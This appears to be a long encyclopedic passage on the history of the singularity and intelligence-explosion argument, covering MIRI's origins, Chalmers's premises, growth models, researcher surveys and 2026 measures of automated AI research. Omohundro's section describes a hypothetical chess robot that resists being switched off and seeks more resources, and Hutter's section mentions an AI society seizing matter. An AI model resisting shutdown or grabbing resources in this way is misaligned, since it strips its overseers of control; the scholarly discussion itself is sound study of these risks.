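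Another of his 2003 papers, "Astronomical Waste", weakens that argument considerably. If people could use the resources of the universe for billions of years, they would lose at most about 1 per cent of the total to a delay of ten million years, but all of it to extinction. So for someone who wants as much happiness as possible in the long run, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

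Delaying superintelligence to make it safer could save lives overall even if we count only people already alive. If, as Yudkowsky assumed, a superintelligence would end death, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths, at 150,000 a day. The world had about 6 billion people at the time, so a year of research that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 60 million of them on average.

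Computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why even a modest goal could lead to trouble. "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) starts with a robot whose only purpose is to win at chess. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. If resisting the owner took the time of 50 games, it would still win 950, so resisting would serve its goal even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

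Similar reasoning leads the robot to acquire more computers and energy, improve its own program and protect its goal from change. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and thought they would appear unless designers took steps to counteract them. The drive to protect goals is partly reassuring, because a machine with good goals would try to keep them as it improved itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. However, a machine with bad goals would also try to keep them.

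The chess example gives Omohundro's argument only limited support. Chess computers never resisted anyone, because they had no model of the world outside the board and no goal beyond the current game. His argument applies to machines that plan over long periods and understand their own situation, so it is more relevant to machines that people might one day build than to those of 2008.

These routes to concern were connected. Bostrom had taken part in the Extropians' debate on Vinge. Omohundro had presented a related paper on self-improving AI at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference. Joy was the outsider, but his alarm had come from Kurzweil.

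### The summits and the university

For some years, people enthusiastic about the singularity and people worried about it shared an audience. In 2001, Kurzweil's website published the introduction *What is Friendly AI?* a month before Yudkowsky released the finished book. The word "Singularitarian" had at first meant someone who believed in the singularity, and later an activist for it. Fourteen years after the word's first use, *The Singularity Is Near* applied it more loosely to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

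In 2006 the Institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, along with sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The Institute held another summit every year from 2007 to 2012. Outsiders found it hard to tell the camps apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan recalls a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky that went badly because Horgan had taken him for a follower of Kurzweil.

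By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were describing the Institute's aim in terms that Kurzweil would hardly have chosen, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law", and said it was not their job to predict whether things would go well. They did not want to give the machine a fixed list of moral rules, since an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might instead do what people would ask of it if they knew more and thought faster, an idea that Yudkowsky (2004) had developed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

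At the 2010 Summit, Legg and his future co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an investor and major donor to the Institute, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. The Summit's organizers feared a careless race to build AI, but their conference helped to finance one of the companies that later led that race. DeepMind's founders also took the danger seriously.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had founded the X Prize for private spaceflight, opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. Despite its name, it awarded no degrees. Students paid $25,000 for a summer course on exponentially improving technologies, such as computing, biotechnology and robotics, and designed projects that might help a billion people within ten years. Shorter courses taught executives how the same trends might affect their businesses. The programme kept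 Kurzweil's exponential curves and most of his optimism, but it did not require anyone to decide what goals a superintelligence should have.

### Giving up the word

In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013, although *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the change in 2012.

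In its announcement, MIRI (2013) gave further reasons for the new name. Researchers who took part in its market research said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The new name was easy to spell and suited a move toward technical research. The Institute had also handed its courses in clear thinking to a separate organisation, which left it free to concentrate on research. A month later, MIRI (2013) described its new website as reflecting a shift away from "movement-building". According to the same timeline, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute from 2011 to 2015, also improved its relations with AI researchers and donors.

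MIRI added that its mission, to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, "of course, remains the same." That had been its mission in recent years, but in 2000 its founders meant to create such an intelligence themselves, as quickly as they could, and assumed that society would benefit.

Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) that he avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in many different senses and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations" that had nothing to do with his argument. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", which describe the danger more precisely. Yudkowsky had already tried to clear up the confusion over the word's meaning in 2007 by distinguishing three schools of thought.

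Bostrom was right about the confusion. A reader can reject Kurzweil's curves, the year 2045 and the hope of living forever and still accept the argument about paperclips. The change also let professors and civil servants discuss the control of advanced AI without seeming to join a movement. But it made the history harder to see. A newcomer who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 might not have guessed how many of the people working on the problem had first met on mailing lists devoted to the singularity.

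### Old warnings and new uses

Concern about dangerous machines predated Yudkowsky's change of mind. Good wanted to give machines the aim of serving people, which is the basic idea of Friendly AI, and Vinge had warned that the human era would soon end. Yudkowsky had learned the word "singularity" from Vinge's writing, so he must have encountered the idea that the event might be a disaster. The early Singularitarians accepted that possibility but still tried to hasten the singularity.

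Yudkowsky and his Institute gave up their belief that a more intelligent mind would be a better one, and with it their plan to build such a mind at once. The warning that such a mind could be dangerous was already old, but neither Good nor Vinge had made the danger a subject of research. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro explained how an indifferent machine could be as deadly as a hostile one, and broke the problem into questions that researchers could work on, such as how a program can rewrite itself without changing its goals. By 2013 an organisation was paying people to work on these questions.

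People who shared the warning drew different conclusions about what to do. In 2000 it led Joy to call for a halt, while Yudkowsky, who feared nanotechnology more, compared suppressing a technology to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". Yudkowsky later moved close to Joy's position. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems, which governments should be willing to enforce by bombing a rogue data centre. According to the biographical article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. His 2001 objection, that humanity is not a "we" that can decide to stop, applies to his own proposal as much as to Joy's, but by then he had concluded that building a safe machine in time was even less likely than stopping.

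## How scholars split the singularity into separate claims

Before the Singularity Institute gave up the word "singularity", Yudkowsky tried to sort out what people meant by it. It annoyed him that they kept mashing different theories together into "Singularity paste". In September 2007 he separated three schools of thought in an essay on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

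| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology helps to produce more technology, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI and other inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what such minds will do, so the future after them is completely unpredictable |
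| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that improve on human intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows very quickly |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, claims to know what those machines will do, which Vinge's school considers impossible. The same forecast contradicts the explosion school's expectation that progress will speed up once machines do the research. The strong form of the explosion claim is also hard to reconcile with the event horizon, because it is a forecast about a period that Vinge's school says nobody can foresee.

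Yudkowsky counted a view of the singularity as a school only if it had premises that led to a conclusion. He left out an old Extropian definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, because nothing interesting followed from it.

Separating the schools makes it easier to see which evidence is relevant to which claim. Kurzweil's chart of computing prices supports the claim of accelerating change but provides little evidence about whether people could understand a superhuman mind. Modis's objections to Kurzweil's milestones don't affect Good's argument.

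### Nine meanings and their growth models

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, went further and listed nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009):

| Meaning | What happens | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake |
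| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent systems make themselves more intelligent still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Minds beyond the human level appear | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the present one | Teilhard de Chardin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection makes society unstable and brings a crisis | Sornette |
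| Inflexion point | Change stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Almost nobody |

Kurzweil places the singularity in a period of ever faster change, while Modis defines it as the moment when change begins to slow. Sandberg mentions a study that put the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925, so by Modis's definition physics reached its singularity before electronic computers existed.

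In Sandberg's simplest model, which he takes from Yudkowsky, machines improve at a constant rate. Suppose that human abilities lie between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. For 95 years they are worse than everybody, and then they overtake all humans within ten years. People would experience this as a sudden leap, even though the machines' progress never sped up.

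Many of the other models come down to one equation. If X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant,

dX/dt = gX^φ

Knowledge grows exponentially when φ is 1 and becomes infinite on a definite date when φ is above 1. Some economists had argued that only exponential growth is plausible, because infinite knowledge is impossible and a φ below 1 implies that people knew nothing at some date in the past. Sandberg objected that a model can be useful without holding for all time. Physicists use Newton's theory of gravity even though it also contains singularities, and von Foerster's formula for population described the data well for decades even though it eventually gives an infinite population.

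A very small change in the assumptions can decide whether a model has a singularity. In one of Sandberg's examples, which follow work by Moravec, the proportional growth rate of knowledge is 1 + ln X, so it rises with the logarithm of what people already know. The result is a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. If the rate is 1 + (ln X)² instead, knowledge becomes infinite when t reaches about 1.57:

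| Time t | Growth rate 1 + ln X | Growth rate 1 + (ln X)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 32.5 | 1.3 million |
| 1.57 | 45 | no value |

For about the first 70 per cent of that time, the formula that leads to infinity gives the lower figure. A forecaster using past data to choose between the two formulas could easily pick the wrong one. Kurzweil discussed such models with Moravec and Vinge and settled on a double exponential, partly because he thought infinite information unlikely. This is a good reason to expect the formula that leads to infinity to fail eventually, but it doesn't show that growth follows a double exponential until then.

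Robin Hanson's model has several singularities, all but one in the past. He found that the world economy had gone through three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times as fast at the first change and about 140 times as fast at the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Two earlier jumps are very little to base a forecast on, but the model at least shows that growth can change abruptly without having accelerated beforehand.

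Sandberg thought that records of past growth bear on accelerating change but probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since both depend on minds that have never existed. Some of the fits to historical data were also extremely weak. One author had used five data points to derive a formula for the dates of great "mindsteps" in human thought, which converge on 2053.

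### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers took the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity" and expanded Good's few sentences into an argument that opponents could attack one premise at a time. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument runs:

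1. Unless a "defeater" such as a war or a ban gets in the way, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after, on the same condition.
4. Without defeaters, then, the world can expect AI++ fairly soon.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Good, Vinge or Kurzweil gave. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

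He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Both arguments support the claim that AI is possible more strongly than the claim that it will arrive within a given period.

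Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limitation, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, since researchers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer. Neural networks have since provided evidence for this view.

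Chalmers's third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers admitted that the thesis might not hold for every system or for ever, but argued that it needed to hold only for one kind of system and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Thorstad later directed much of his criticism at this thesis.

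Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. They can substitute a narrower ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, that program can write a better one, and so on, then programming ability will explode. This would matter outside programming only if other abilities improved as well. Better programming might well help with science but do little for making peace. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities are connected in this way to make an explosion interesting, but he regarded the extent of the connections as an open question.

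A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The definition has to be narrow, because almost any prediction would be safe if it ended with "unless something prevents it." Chalmers's examples include wars, shortages, laws, and a lack of desire to go ahead. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or their machines would decide against building a successor. This makes his conclusion much weaker than Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can. But when Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would probably not try to stop AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

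Chalmers counts shortages as defeaters, though he admits it is sometimes unclear whether a shortage prevents people from using an ability or means they never had it. If machine researchers know how to look for a better design but have too few computers to test their ideas, all of Chalmers's premises could be true and there would still be no explosion. A critic who thinks factories, chips or experiments will hold back progress can therefore accept the whole argument.

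### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article but thought that Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asks whether an explosion of speed would also be an explosion of intelligence, and whether anyone could tell.

He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If the computers running the simulation become twice as fast, the minds and everything around them speed up together, so the inhabitants notice no change unless they can look outside, where everything seems to slow down. If the computers speed up hyperbolically, an endless future for the inhabitants fits into a finite time outside. Even then, life inside would seem to go on at a normal pace.

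People outside would see the change at first but could not follow it for long. If the simulated society ran a thousand times as fast as theirs, they could record it and play it back slowly, but after a year they would have watched only one of the thousand years that had passed inside. Hutter adds that efficiently compressed data look like random noise, so outsiders might eventually be unable to distinguish an advanced society from noise. He concludes that possibly nobody would experience an intelligence explosion as such.

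This depends on speeding up the whole world. Machine researchers who had to wait for real factories and experiments would notice how slow these had become. People outside could also test the society without understanding it, by giving it problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found. Such a test would show that the society had become more capable, but it might not show whether its members were more intelligent or had just had more time.

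Hutter distinguishes an outward explosion, in which the society keeps taking over more matter to build computers, from an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient. In an outward explosion, outsiders would compete with the society for resources and soon have nowhere to flee, while an inward explosion would leave them alone. This difference matters more to outsiders than whether "intelligence" is the right word for what is growing.

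Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighting simpler ones more heavily, and ranges from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it. On this measure, intelligence can approach an upper limit but can't grow without end.

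Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that, thinking faster can't improve their play. Perfect play also exists in principle for chess, but computing it is far beyond any practical computer. Hutter shows that a change of scale can make progress toward such a limit look like an explosion. Replacing a score I between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. He finds the original scale more sensible for chess, but a tiny advantage might decide the result between nearly perfect players. He doubts that people are near the maximum, which would leave plenty of room for machines to surpass them.

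### A sceptical panel and a book of replies

A little earlier, AI researchers had examined the idea through their main American professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. The panel met the following February at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

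*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by the panel's chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panellists suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The chairs also wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

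The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009 but weak evidence about the argument, because it disputes none of Good's steps and gives no probability. Slow progress in 2009 was a reason to expect human-level AI later, but it had little bearing on what would happen afterwards. Some members made the panel's most useful suggestion, which was that researchers should define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, so that somebody could work out how likely and how dangerous each was.

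Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) brought supporters and critics together in the academic volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. It treats a future of superintelligent machines separately from one in which people enhance their bodies and minds until they are no longer human in the present sense. Of its 20 chapters, 17 have at least one reply by another author. For example, Vinge and Kurzweil both answer Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". Eden later proposed that careful accounts of the singularity share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. By that standard, Sandberg's example of machines gaining one point a year is not a singularity.

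The volume also reprints the panel's report, Horvitz's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. In a reply, the computer scientist Itamar Arel warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was surprisingly relaxed. He agreed with the panel about improving cooperation between people and computers, and wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

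### What researchers think of the argument

In a 2017 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a precise version of the explosion argument, which held that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback might make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of those who answered, 12 per cent thought the argument was quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 per cent thought it likely, and 21 per cent gave it about an even chance. Another 24 per cent thought it unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. More researchers leaned against the argument than for it, even though the question assumed that machines would do the research.

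A newer survey by the AAAI asked a different question and got a more negative answer. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the association reported in March 2025 that 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Scaling is only one possible route to Chalmers's first premise, so a researcher could doubt it and still expect an explosion if another route worked.

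For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the newest study of opinions on the explosion itself, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power.

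Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen confident objections fail one after another. Academics had learned from decades of broken promises to distrust large claims, and one interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups also have incentives for their views, since companies have to impress investors and academics have to satisfy sceptical reviewers.

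The interviews are more useful for understanding these views than for estimating how common they are. Field and colleagues deliberately sought researchers who had already written or thought about the subject, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion would mean "exponential growth in AI capabilities". Someone who expects capabilities to keep doubling at a constant rate could expect an explosion in this sense, but not the much faster runaway that Grace and colleagues had asked about. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore can't show whether opinion has changed, although the interviews do suggest that researchers at the leading companies now take the subject seriously.

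### The self-improvement claim becomes a model

Yudkowsky helped make the argument testable in 2013 by restating it as a question about reinvestment. He asked how large the return is when a mind uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. Economists had long asked the same question about money and machinery. Later researchers narrowed it to AI development, because AI companies keep records of their computers, spending and system performance.

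Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined one claim separately in Forethought's 2025 report on a possible software explosion, in which AI would improve ever faster on a fixed stock of computers. The main obstacles they consider are that fixed stock and the time needed to train each new system. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two other possibilities. Progress might accelerate only when AI also improves chip design, or only when it also automates the factories that make chips. Software improvements take effect fastest, while new factories take longest. If software improvements alone are not enough, adding better chip design or automated factories might still produce an explosion, but people would probably have more time to see it coming.

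In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also separate the growth of AI from the explosions in technology and industry that might follow. They argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even without Good's loop of AI improving itself.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has also acquired another meaning. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect the next intelligence explosion to come from societies of AI agents and people whose combined abilities exceed those of any one system. This is closer to the phase transition on Sandberg's list than to Good's machine, and evidence for either kind of explosion would not support the other.

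In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion by its speed, saying that AI would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The co-authors include Horvitz, who had set up the sceptical panel eighteen years earlier, and Davidson, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. These employees know the subject well, but they work for companies trying to automate their own research.

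They start from the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for a growing automated workforce to more than offset the growing difficulty of its work. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

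Several obstacles could hinder an explosion, however. Long training runs now take three months or more, and a few tasks that machines can't do might hold up the rest. Computing power may be the most important limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if larger AI systems need proportionally larger experiments, but it might if small experiments are enough to predict how large systems will behave. Chan and colleagues considered the evidence mixed. They judged that automation had not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

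Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two kinds of improvement and finds that neither can make up for a lack of the other. Greater capability lets AI take over more research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same computers do more work on the tasks it has already taken over. An explosion needs both. If people still have to do part of the work at their old speed, that part becomes the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Even if machines can do everything, a fixed stock of computers can run only a fixed number of machine researchers unless efficiency improves.

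Recent progress in capability appears fast enough for an explosion, but progress in efficiency is very close to the borderline. Tadepalli ran the model with many plausible values for the uncertain quantities, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. This figure is not quite a real-world probability, because the model keeps computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, while companies have been increasing both. The result is still more useful than an unexplained "likely" or "unlikely", because it helps researchers decide what to measure next. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result.

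### What AI companies measured in 2026

Code is the easiest thing to count. In 2026 Google said that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code and that engineers reviewed it. The share had been 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent a year later, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026, Chan and colleagues report. But these shares don't measure how much faster AI improves. Engineers might spend the time they save on checking the code, or they might ask for programs nobody would have bothered to write before.

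Anthropic also estimated that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is closer to Good's idea because it covers whole pieces of work, but it doesn't measure the effect on the pace of progress. That effect could be limited if the remaining 74 per cent includes steps that must be finished before other work can continue.

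Automating a quarter of the work need not make a company much faster. Suppose that all tasks take the same effort, and that AI removes all the human labour from 26 per cent of them but saves nothing on the rest. The researchers can then get through about 35 per cent more work than before. The real gain must be larger if AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, but writing a program faster doesn't shorten the wait for experiments.

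Other tests compare AI systems with human researchers on the same tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas the best systems in 2023 could manage only tasks that take seconds. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and systems that do well on a test don't always speed up real work.

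Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than carrying them out. Two of them thought the hardest part would be telling good ideas from bad ones. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems now do this better than human experts, predicting more accurately which ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Better choices save computing power, and a shortage of it might otherwise hold back an intelligence explosion. But success at such predictions can't show how much faster a whole company would advance.

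In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. That definition is much broader than Good's idea because it includes ordinary programming help and lets people stay in charge of every step.

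AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before. Suppose AI research becomes twice as hard over a year while AI makes the researchers twice as productive. Progress then continues at its old pace, but without AI it would have been half as fast. The article also connects self-improvement with more frequent releases, but a company can release models more often without improving them more quickly.

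To tell how much AI contributes to a company's progress, researchers need to estimate how fast the company would have advanced without it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide research spending among people, computers for experiments and computers that run AI researchers. Researchers could also use these figures to better estimate the returns to research effort, and so whether progress would accelerate if machines took over the rest of the work.

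## How the predicted dates have fared

Forecasters have named years for the singularity, or for steps toward it, since at least 1962. Von Foerster's doomsday has passed, and so have enough of these years to compare the forecasts with events.

People often misjudge these predictions because they confuse three different kinds. The first is of a computer as powerful as a brain, which is only hardware and may have no intelligent software to run. The second is of human-level AI, a machine that can do what people can do. The third is of the singularity, which most of these writers think requires machines well beyond human level. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, and repeated both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

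| Author and year | Kind of event | Forecast | Date | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware | A $10 million computer matches one brain (10¹³ calculations a second) | 2010 | Met early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Hardware | A supercomputer matches one brain (2 × 10¹⁶) | 2009 | Met in 2012 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Hardware | A $4,000 computer does the same | 2019 | Missed, and still not met |
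| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level AI | Robots match people | About 2040 | Open |
| Good, 1962 | Singularity | Machines design better machines | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Singularity | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Singularity | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
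| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | A year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains | 2045 | Open |

The only forecast in the table that came true on time concerned hardware. In 2003 Virginia Tech, an American university, built a computer for about $5 million that exceeded Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power. It was no more intelligent than other computers of its day. Moravec had estimated the power needed to run a mind, but the neural networks that now do some human work must first be trained, which takes far more computing than running them. The largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would have taken the Virginia Tech computer about 300,000 years.

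Kurzweil set a higher figure for the brain's speed, and supercomputers reached it later than he predicted. When a critic called his forecast for 2009 laughably wrong, Kurzweil (2010) replied in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that IBM was already building a supercomputer that fast, which would start work in 2012, and it did start that year. His forecast for cheap machines has been much less accurate. Seven years after the date he gave, $4,000 still doesn't buy that speed.

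Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks better than his dates for hardware. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and took the program for the person 73 per cent of the time. The bet's rules are much harder, with three judges who each interview every candidate for two hours, but Kurzweil has a good chance of winning. He has also made a stronger claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include physical work such as plumbing.

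Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and his range has four years left to run.

### Always twenty years away

Sceptics have long joked that AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested that claim. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

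Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint if somebody gave a range. If somebody gave a date only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the study mixes two events that the table above lists separately.

Of the 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39 per cent). If the dates had been spread evenly over the following 75 years, only about 13 per cent would have fallen in any ten-year window.

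Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. The hope of immortality may have influenced him, but it doesn't explain AI forecasts in general.

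The study became best known for a different, mistaken result, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that showed how each person had arrived at a date. The entry "expert authority" in that column meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, so an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

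Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among people trying to build general AI, 54 per cent of predictions placed it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. Half the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but they clearly differ. The people in the most optimistic group also chose to work on the problem, which few would do for a whole career if they did not expect to see the machine built.

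After the correction, every group except the last still tended to predict AI in about twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala had found it ominous that 15 failed predictions showed much the same pattern as the rest. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if it was old or named an early date, so the failures were not a fair sample, and 15 is too few to say much about a pattern. People who expect AI in 200 years are also less likely to publish a date.

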